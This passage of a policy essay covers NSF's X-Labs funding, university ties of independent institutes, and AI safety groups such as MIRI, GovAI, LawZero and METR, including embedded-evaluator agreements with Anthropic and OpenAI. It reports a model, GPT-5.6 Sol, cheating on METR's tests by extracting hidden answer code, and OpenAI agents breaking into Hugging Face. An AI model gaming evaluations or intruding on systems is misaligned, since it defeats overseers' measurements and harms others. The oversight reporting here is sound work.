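Each lab could still be very large for an independent institute. At $50 million a year, a lab would spend about three times what the Santa Fe Institute spent in 2024, and as much in one year as Convergent expected its most expensive FROs to spend in total. A lab that received the maximum for six years would cost $300 million, and five of them would use up the full $1.5 billion. At the other extreme, a lab that received $10 million a year for four years would cost $40 million, and NSF could fund about 37.

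NSF would learn more about whether the model works from many small labs, because it could compare them and a few failures would not end the program. Five large labs could attempt projects that no FRO can afford. NSF seems to be leaning towards a few large labs. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that it planned perhaps half a dozen, at up to $300 million each.

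### Did other programs pay for it?

The angriest part of the dispute began in June 2026, when Mervis reported in Science that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programs by 20 to 30 percent or more, although the agency's overall budget had fallen by only 3 percent. On 18 June the head of one unit in mathematics and physical sciences told staff that its budget would be 30 percent below the previous year's $260 million. That is a cut of about $78 million, or half of what X-Labs would cost in an average year. Unnamed sources inside and outside NSF suspected that the cuts were meant to free up money for X-Labs. NSF declined to comment.

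Daniel Correa of the Federation of American Scientists rejected the accusation. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026), he wrote that X-Labs uses TIP's own budget and takes nothing from other directorates. He put its cost at about 2 percent of NSF's research budget. That estimate is about right, since $150 million is 1.9 percent of the $8.1 billion that Congress approved for NSF's research directorates.

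The cuts are well documented, but the evidence about their purpose is much weaker, because Mervis's sources were guessing at a motive. NSF had also made only about half as many awards as at the same point in the previous year, according to figures from Grace van Deelen, a reporter for the earth-science magazine Eos. Some NSF units did not learn their budgets until mid-June, so this delay could have happened without X-Labs, even though it can look like part of the same plan.

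Correa's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because TIP could pay for X-Labs from its own budget and still have received a larger budget at the expense of other directorates. Mervis mentioned rumours that NSF was withholding $1 billion or more of the directorates' money. Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* then reported that NSF was withholding $1 billion for a special White House project. X-Labs could account for that much only if NSF set aside two-thirds of the program's ten-year budget at once. The best test would compare what each directorate spent in the year to 30 September with what Congress had intended. If TIP's spending rose by about as much as the others' fell, Mervis's sources were probably right.

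Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*. He accused the administration of cutting as much basic research as possible to put the money into an experiment. X-Labs is 2 percent of the budget, so it can't be absorbing all of that money, but the president's 2027 request, which would cut NSF's research budget by more than half, makes Lane's suspicion easier to understand. Julia Phillips, a former NSF board member, also objected to the applied focus, saying that discovery research is the basis of any new technology. Correa replies that better instruments help basic scientists too, which is true of the instruments topic but less obviously true of the other four.

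### Should government pay for independent labs at all?

According to Correa, the MIT economist Pierre Azoulay doubts, in a 2026 essay in Science, that government funding is the right way to expand the independent lab model. Correa calls the case careful but disagrees with it.

Correa answers that philanthropists have already taken the early risk and cannot afford to go much further. His best precedent is the brain science institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started with $100 million in 2003. A coordinated team there mapped which genes are active in each part of the mouse brain, and the federal BRAIN Initiative later relied on that work. Correa also points to TIP's regional innovation program, in which $135 million of federal money drew more than $2 billion in matching commitments. But funders can commit money before they are ready to pay it, and Perimeter's governments had to wait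 for Lazaridis to say when he would pay.

The recent evidence from FROs is thinner than Correa suggests. He repeats the claim of a 27-fold saving in proteomics, which depends heavily on the comparison method, and most of the teams have not finished. He also helped promote the original FRO proposal, so he is not neutral. A small public trial still seems reasonable, provided NSF publishes enough for outsiders to see which labs failed. Kratsios's advice that every agency should start copying X-Labs now is much harder to justify, because NSF does not yet have results from a single lab.

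The Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already employ large technical teams, are another option for the government. In *Debate*, Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026) disagree about whether such laboratories can change enough to do this work. Cabana is more hopeful, while Recht and Reinhardt think new institutions are more likely to succeed.

### Political control

An X-Lab will have wide freedom over its daily work, but NSF can end it at either go/no-go decision. Public science usually guards against favouritism mostly through procedures such as published criteria, standard terms and outside review. Other-transaction agreements let officials replace some of these with negotiation, which saves time under good officials but gives bad ones more room for abuse.

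NSF is also short of independent oversight. Its director resigned in April 2025, and a year later the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which had helped govern the agency. The president's choice for the next director, the investor Jim O'Neill, was still awaiting Senate confirmation when Physics World reported on X-Labs. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of June 29, 2026* reports that Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, suggested at a June hearing that White House appointees were now approving NSF's grants. NSF also declined to comment on that.

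Correa accepts that X-Labs need public accountability but wants it to focus on results. The public should be able to find out what NSF funded and what came of it, without officials having to approve every step. That would eventually expose a bad lab, but it would do less to stop NSF from choosing a lab for political reasons or dropping one whose leaders had annoyed the administration. Publishing the criteria for phase 1, the reviewers' scores, and the reasons for each go/no-go decision would help prevent both and add little work for the teams.

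A lab could protect itself better by finding other funders, as the Santa Fe Institute did in the late 1980s. But the larger an X-Lab's NSF award, the harder it is to replace, and a lab that needs $50 million a year will struggle to do so.

### Milestones for work without a stated goal

Russell told Ruiz he had long wondered why government could not "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". He argued that nobody knows what the world will look like in five or ten years with superintelligence coming, so optimizing for one aim is fragile and NSF should try many ways of funding research.

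This is a good argument for variety among institutions. It applies equally to the research inside them, but milestone payments discourage variety there. A team paid for reaching agreed goals has a reason to keep to them even after it has found a better question. Convergent gave up DARPA-style targets for much the same reason. Watney warns in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that some of the most important AI projects in science may be too speculative for traditional grants. Milestone payments could shut out the same projects.

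NSF could write more forgiving milestones, since it negotiates the schedule with each team. It could pay a team for completing a decisive test, whatever the result, or for proving that a design cannot work. It could also let a team replace its later milestones after an outside review. These terms would suit research with a recognizable goal but an uncertain method. A team trying to build a much more sensitive quantum sensor might abandon three designs and still know what success would look like. Allen's scientists also had a clear measure of progress, because they could count the genes they had mapped.

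They would do little for quantum gravity or early work on existential risk, where much of the job is working out what the question is. NSF could pay such a group for holding seminars and writing reports, but these would show only that its members were busy. Reviewers would have to judge the quality of the thinking directly, and then NSF might as well give a block grant and review it every few years. Even a team that passes every decision gets less than seven years of funding, which is short for long-horizon research.

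New X-Labs topics would not change this, because the problem is how NSF pays. A group without a stated goal would need something closer to Watney's X01 awards for basic science, with the long-term block grants from his earlier version.

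## University affiliation without university hosting

Scientists who leave a university for an X-Lab or a focused research organization usually give up the title of professor and access to doctoral students. A university affiliation can restore both, while the institute still employs its own staff, holds its own money and answers to its own board.

Affiliations range from a name on a website to a tenured chair. The table lists the common ones from weakest to strongest, with their usual terms.

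| Tie | What the institute gains | What the university gains | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named adviser | A well-known name and occasional advice | Usually nothing | The adviser or the institute, at any time |
| Visiting title | Library access and colleagues for a fixed period | Talks and collaboration at little cost | The university, by not renewing |
| Adjunct post | An academic title, sometimes with the right to supervise | Cheap teaching | The department, usually at the end of a term |
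| Joint supervision | Doctoral students | Extra supervisors and often money for students | The university, though current students normally finish |
| Joint degree | A recognized qualification for its own course | Good students whom the institute helps to teach | Either side, on the notice in their agreement |
| Full faculty appointment | Senior staff with full academic standing | A professor whose salary someone else may pay | The university, but only for grave cause if the post has tenure |

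A university can grant a full appointment without paying any of the salary. In the University of California, San Francisco's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) for Joint Senate Appointments* (2019), a template for professors shared with Berkeley, Berkeley's share of the job is 0 percent. The professor still joins Berkeley's academic senate, votes in a department there and has access to its graduate students. An independent institute wants much the same rights for its scientists. Canada's AI institutes and Santa Fe's external faculty work differently, because the university is the main employer.

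### The Whitehead Institute and MIT

The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has relied on full faculty appointments since 1982. Its founder, Edwin Whitehead, made his money in medical instruments. On 9 October 1980, he discussed a home for the institute with both MIT and Harvard Medical School. He brought with him David Baltimore, a Nobel-winning MIT biologist who became the institute's first director.

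MIT's leaders did not object to an independent board but wanted one or two seats on it, according to a memo by Whitehead (1980). They were more nervous about an institute near the centre of campus than about one at its edge. Whitehead offered to house some MIT biologists in about a quarter of the building in exchange for a site. Baltimore had worried that the institute would upset MIT's pay structure, and Whitehead assured him that he was against "buying" staff with unusually high salaries (Whitehead, 1980).

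Harvard wanted more control. The medical school's dean expected nearly all the senior scientists to hold joint posts, and Harvard would run its usual search for each one. Whitehead (1980) concluded that this would give Harvard "virtual power of selection". He accepted it anyway because he thought it was a good form of quality control, and Baltimore found it tolerable.

By September 1981 Whitehead had settled on MIT and was offering about $127 million. He would pay $20 million for a building and $5 million a year to run it, and would later replace the yearly payments with a $100 million endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Faculty Debates Proposed Facility*. MIT would receive $7.5 million for unforeseen costs. At a payout rate of 4.5 percent, that would yield about $340,000 a year, which would be little help if the institute failed and MIT had to pay the institute's tenured professors.

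Faculty critics asked whether the institute's scientists would get special treatment in tenure decisions, and whether they would be more loyal to the institute than to MIT. The first worry was reasonable, because a department that can have a professor for free has a reason to lower its standards. The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (1)* (1981) reported that MIT was said to have preferred to receive the money and use it independently.

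The faculty had no formal veto. According to *Governance and How to Use It* (Fuller, 2024), whose account is based on the minutes, President Paul Gray told a special meeting of 90 professors on 30 September that the affiliation was "not a matter for faculty vote". But he and the provost later wrote that they would not wish to proceed if the faculty collectively opposed it. Before the next debate, professors could read the draft agreement and a resolution against affiliating on its terms.

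On 18 November, 350 professors attended the meeting. The provost explained newly clarified terms, and some attendees said they now viewed the plan more favourably. The resolution failed, and the professors then overwhelmingly approved a substitute that supported the affiliation but acknowledged its risks. MIT's governing board approved the plan in December, although some professors still thought it would damage MIT's academic integrity, according to *Council Debates MIT Research Facility*.

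The Whitehead Institute and MIT's biology department now choose the institute's members jointly. The institute alone is responsible for the members' salaries and research, and much of its research money comes from competitive federal grants, according to Whitehead Institute (2025). In December 2025 the institute had 19 members and five Fellows, who skip the usual postdoctoral years and run their own laboratories. Graduate students at the institute earn their degrees through the MIT department.

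In *Establishing a successful biomedical research institute*, an MIT business-school thesis, Kong (2002) lists the affiliation among the reasons for Whitehead's success, along with the institute's scientists, endowment and location. A single institute with all four can't show how much each mattered, but Whitehead does show that an institute can share its appointments with a university for more than 40 years without losing control of its money.

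### The Arc Institute and three universities

The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, has a similar arrangement with Stanford, Berkeley and UCSF. The biochemist Silvana Konermann, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, founded it in 2021. Donors promised more than $650 million, according to Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding* (2021).

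Arc employs its senior scientists, called core investigators, and funds their laboratories for renewable eight-year terms. Arc said at its launch that they can hold tenured, tenure-track or adjunct posts at a partner university, and that doctoral students from all three universities can work in their laboratories. Arc announced its ninth core investigator in 2025.

Arc and its partners make their decisions separately. In November 2025, Arc and Stanford's bioengineering department advertised a single job that required candidates to apply twice. According to Stanford's advertisement, *Associate or Full Professor* (Association Trends), each would run its own search, and both committees would have to choose the same person. Arc would employ the scientist and provide the laboratory, while Stanford would grant a tenured professorship and expect the scientist to teach undergraduates and graduate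 students.

The scientist would have a permanent title from Stanford and a renewable job at Arc. Such an agreement has to settle who pays the scientist if Arc does not renew the job after eight years. If the university has to pay, it has taken on a large risk in return for eight years without paying the salary. Otherwise, the scientist keeps the tenured title but has no guaranteed income.

The universities get some direct benefits. Professors who stay on campus can receive unrestricted seed grants from Arc, and Stanford's core investigators can use Arc's technology centres. *From AI to Cancer, Arc Institute Supports Curiosity-Driven Science at UCSF* (Gadye, 2023) reports that Arc was due to support nine UCSF faculty members that year. But one of them, Hani Goodarzi, was moving to Palo Alto as a core investigator. A university that agrees to such a move keeps the scientist as a colleague and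 teacher but has one fewer laboratory on campus, and perhaps less overhead from grants.

UCSF now consults its faculty on these agreements. Under a memorandum from UCSF Academic Senate (2023), the chancellor must notify the senate of any new agreement with a private research institute that affects the status of faculty or students. The senate then has ten business days to comment on the draft, subject to any confidentiality rules, before the chancellor makes the final decision. This is much faster than MIT's autumn of meetings, but a few committee members reading a confidential draft are less likely to win better terms than 350 professors meeting together.

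### Perimeter's degrees from Waterloo

Perimeter cannot award degrees, so it runs its master's programme, Perimeter Scholars International, jointly with the University of Waterloo. Perimeter chooses and funds about 25 students a year from several hundred applicants, according to Perimeter Institute's *PSI Frequently Asked Questions*. Its academic staff also assess the students, who receive only "credit" or "no credit" for each course, according to Perimeter Institute's *Masters Program*.

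Waterloo sets the conditions for the degree, including its own English-language requirements. It normally requires a first degree in physics or a related field, although Perimeter welcomes applicants who learned physics without taking a degree in it. Graduates receive a certificate from Perimeter and a Master of Science from Waterloo, and only Waterloo can confirm that a student has earned the degree. In return, Waterloo gets carefully chosen students whom Perimeter funds and largely teaches.

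Perimeter's doctoral students depend less on a single partner than its master's students do. A Perimeter professor supervises each doctoral student, and one of several partner universities awards the degree, according to Perimeter Institute slides. If Waterloo withdrew from the master's programme, Perimeter could keep teaching the course, but its certificate alone would help students much less in applying for doctorates elsewhere.

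### BERI: outside help for groups inside universities

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) reverses this pattern. It is an independent charity that gives free services to university-hosted research groups. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI's *Mission* (2021) lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford among the groups BERI has worked with.

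BERI offers help that is hard or impossible to get through university channels, such as buying equipment, software and food. BERI says it had provided more than $6 million of support at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere by July 2023. It can also pay people, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant to BERI for stipends on a Stanford group's summer research programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

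The groups keep their university's name, posts and students while gaining some of an independent institute's speed. The university gets better-supported researchers at no cost. However, universities have purchasing rules partly to catch waste and conflicts of interest, and a group that spends through an outside charity can avoid some of those checks, so the charity has to do them itself.

BERI also relies heavily on a few donors. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. And it cannot replace a host that withdraws. BERI could pay for things FHI needed, but only Oxford could lift its hiring freeze or renew its employees' contracts.

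### Borrowed legitimacy

An institute that cites an affiliation with a famous university benefits from the university's reputation. Whether the affiliation should impress readers depends on what the university checked. Before granting tenure, a department usually reads the candidate's work, asks outside experts for letters and takes a vote, knowing that it may have the person as a colleague for decades. Doctoral examiners read the candidate's thesis. An adjunct title may need little more than one professor's recommendation, and someone listed as an adviser may not have read anything the institute has published.

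Even tenure is a university's judgement of a person at one time. Universities don't normally review their professors' papers before publication. Journals and conferences do, but many institutes also publish reports that they submit to neither. A reader who sees "Stanford University" under an author's name on such a report can infer that Stanford once thought the author worth appointing, possibly for work in another subject, but not that anyone else at Stanford has read the report.

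Readers can also wrongly assume that a university has vetted everyone at a partner institute. Arc's Science Fellows are not faculty and get no automatic academic appointment, according to Grantable's *Arc Science Fellows Program*. But because Arc can truthfully call itself a partner of Stanford, a reader might easily assume that Stanford had vetted the fellows too. An institute can avoid most of this confusion by listing each person's university titles and stating who, if anyone, outside the institute reviewed each report.

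Real scrutiny from a university constrains speculative research. An institute that hires only people whom a department will also appoint gives that department a veto over its hiring, which may be just what the institute's founders wanted to escape. The veto probably made little difference to Whitehead, because molecular biology was already respectable. It was a serious problem for FHI, which wanted senior people from outside philosophy.

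Robert Spekkens, a physicist at Perimeter, hesitated to do his doctorate in quantum foundations because the field was disreputable and jobs in it were scarce, according to Perimeter Institute's *Perimeter Scholars International (PSI)*. Perimeter was opening as he finished, and it was willing to take a risk on the field. If it had needed a physics department's approval for every appointment, it might have made safer appointments.

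A new institute could reasonably combine the two methods, as Whitehead and Arc do, by appointing most senior scientists jointly with a university and choosing some fellows on its own. The joint appointments would give it outside judgement and a supply of students, but it would need to find other critics for the fellows' work.

### When a tie ends

An independent institute that loses its affiliation keeps its staff and money, but it may have to stop taking doctoral students. If the affiliation exempted it from the cap on American visas, it may also lose that exemption. The university still has to see enrolled students through their degrees and may have tenured professors to support.

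A scientist who loses a post at an institute does not automatically lose the university post. The biologist David Sabatini left Whitehead in August 2021 after an investigation into sexual harassment. MIT had to decide separately what to do about his tenure, and told its student newspaper, The Tech (2021), that it was reviewing the report. Sabatini sued the institute and its director that October. Williams, in *Cell Biologist David Sabatini Fired for Sexual Harassment*, reports that he resigned from MIT on 1 April 2022, after the university recommended revoking his tenure.

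The institute could therefore act without waiting for MIT's tenure procedure, while Sabatini kept his MIT post for another seven months. Whitehead employed 35 of the 39 members of his laboratory, so it planned individual meetings to help them move to other laboratories.

A university can also turn against a whole laboratory's work. In October 1969, during the Vietnam War, more than 95 percent of MIT's faculty voted to provisionally keep its ties with two defence laboratories, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). MIT eventually kept the Lincoln Laboratory but gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo moon landings. The Instrumentation Laboratory became an independent nonprofit in 1973 and still operates in Cambridge, now as Draper.

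Draper had government customers who wanted its work, and MIT gave it time to become a separate legal body that could employ its own engineers and sign its own contracts. FHI had outside donors, but Oxford employed its staff and held its grants until FHI closed.

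## AI safety and existential-risk institutes that already work outside universities

FHI had to close when Oxford decided to stop renewing its contracts. Several other groups that study AI's risks employ their own staff, so no university faculty can close them. They depend on donors instead, and some also depend on the AI companies they study.

### MIRI: two decades of theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. He first meant to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Within a few years he decided that it would be dangerous by default, and the institute began to study how to make it safe. MIRI has never employed more than a few dozen people and has had few formal ties to universities.

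Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's best-known technical result, *Logical Induction*, in 2016. They asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that anyone who knows the axioms also knows everything that follows from them. Their algorithm runs an imaginary market in bets on statements, where each bet pays $1 if the statement is true and its price is the reasoner's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Such a market will settle on about 10 percent for the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone computes the digit.

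Outsiders could check this work, and their reviews affected MIRI's funding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked academics to review the institute's earlier papers, came away with strong reservations and gave it $500,000. The next year, after an outside machine-learning researcher reviewed logical induction very favourably, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million.

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research secret by default, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner. Two years later it reported that its main new line of research had largely failed. Few outsiders could tell whether the ideas were bad or the team had given up too early, and nobody else could build on them.

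In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in 2025. MIRI could afford this change because of two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, about $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, which together were enough for roughly three years of its spending. A mathematics department would be unlikely to let one of its groups campaign to halt the technology the group studied.

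### One group from Oxford and one from Mila

The political scientist Allan Dafoe built the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI. It left Oxford in 2021, the year Dafoe moved to DeepMind. FHI's hiring freeze would have given any group that wanted to grow a good reason to leave. GovAI's first host outside the university was Effective Ventures, a fiscal sponsor for several effective altruism projects, so it was not yet legally independent.

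GovAI works mostly on questions governments are likely to face within a few years. Its researchers contributed to a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues on why computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can shut users out, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. GovAI also runs three-month fellowships, and former fellows now work in governments and AI companies. Officials need answers before a law passes, so GovAI loses less by leaving academic publishing than a group of theorists would.

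Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. That was about five times what MIRI spent in a year, but LawZero also has to pay to train models. A Canadian AI chair's grant of roughly C$150,000 a year would cover little of that cost.

Bengio and colleagues had described LawZero's central idea, "Scientist AI", in a paper that February. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, unlike the agents that AI companies mostly build. It would propose competing explanations of the evidence and weigh them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and blocks the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. For this to work, the estimates must stay accurate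 when a very capable agent proposes something unlike anything in the training data, and nobody can establish that by argument alone.

### METR and the trouble with measuring

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what the most advanced AI systems can do. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and the team became independent in late 2023. The following year METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme run by the conference organizer TED.

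METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

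| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. METR therefore relied on the developer for some of its evidence even when assessing only what the model could do.

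### What this work needs that physics does not

AI evaluators often cannot start work without a company's permission, whereas a theorist at Perimeter can study quantum gravity without it. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and outside testers have traditionally seen only the finished version, shortly before launch. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argued that this is too late. Its example was an attack in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The behaviour arose well before outsiders would normally have tested anything. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

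For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

An institute that holds such material becomes a target for thieves and needs tighter security than the Santa Fe Institute ever has. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

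Computing power is expensive too, but a company can lend it. Matching pay is harder. A physicist who leaves Perimeter will probably go to a university, whereas a good evaluator can join an AI company for a higher salary and shares. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and it can't let staff make up the difference by investing in the company they assess, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity among its conditions for independence. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company later, which is presumably why OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

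### The 2026 access agreements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 15 October that it had given a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have desks and computers at the company and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

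A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms and states that they are not comparable to an employee's access. The table compares three of the agreements. The information about limits on Apollo's publications comes from Apollo's own summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

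| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal tools | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company may remove | Information in predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
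| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The ban on results about internal models is a serious limit because the public will learn nothing from this exercise about the models that Apollo thought outsiders most needed to examine.

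METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before having any substantial conversation, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied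 that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### What METR was able to publish

One large assessment shows how redaction works in practice. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase.

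METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. It could redact anything non-public from this assessment, whereas the new October terms limit redactions to predefined categories. But information that could help a rival seems likely to fall within those categories too, so METR may not be able to publish much more under the new terms.

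The access was still useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have reached that second judgement from the public report alone.

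A UK House of Commons committee then asked to see the redacted material. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

### Independent of whom?

METR controls its own hiring, and no university can freeze its budget, so it does well by the usual tests of an independent institute. It is weaker on the other two parts of autonomy, setting its agenda and publishing, because a company can refuse its requests for data and can remove from its reports what it learns from the data it does get. FHI at Oxford was in nearly the reverse position, with more freedom over its agenda and publications than over its hiring and budget.

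Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last point seems right. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers and the banks cannot dismiss them.

METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information.

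The later agreements improve on that in one respect. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A company can therefore no longer conceal that it withheld something important. Readers still have to take the evaluator's word for what the evidence meant, which is uncomfortable in a field with so few settled methods. Cotra (2026) makes this objection to auditing AI companies in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant checks a firm's figures against accepted standards, but there is no accepted way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence published, so that scientists can argue about it and standards can develop.

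I do not expect companies to publish their training methods voluntarily while they are racing one another. A government could require companies to show the evidence to a regulator or several competing evaluators, which would protect trade secrets and still allow a second opinion. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

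### A few donors

These institutes share many of the same funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported FHI, MIRI, GovAI, LawZero and BERI. Its four main grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 totaled about $14.6 million. Tallinn has supported MIRI, LawZero and BERI, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has also donated to LawZero. An institute that loses one of these funders can apply to the others, but the funders know one another, read the same research and may well lose interest for the same reasons.

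Their wealth also rises and falls together. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owe their fortune largely to Facebook, Tallinn made his in technology, and Buterin's is in cryptocurrency. All three kinds of asset fell sharply in 2022, the year the field lost its newest large donor.

That donor was the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it with colleagues in February 2022. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, much of it for work on AI and other existential risks. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

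How long a grantee could last depended on its savings and on how much it relied on the fund:

months left = 12 × reserves ÷ (yearly budget × share from the lost donor)

Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year, has $1 million in reserve, and loses a donor. If that donor supplied a quarter of its budget, the institute has 12 months to find a replacement or make cuts. If the donor supplied half, it has six months, and at 90 percent a little over three. Most foundations would struggle to consider a new application that quickly.

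Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts made in the two years before the filing, and sometimes earlier ones, because the recipients gave nothing of equal value in return. Effective Ventures, GovAI's host, agreed to repay about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR's team then worked, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. In the example above, a $1 million repayment would use up the entire reserve on the first day.

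Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply to it for help. This probably saved some good projects, but it made the field even more dependent on its largest funder. Perimeter was much safer when its founder's fortune shrank, because he had already given the money and was solvent.

### The closed circle

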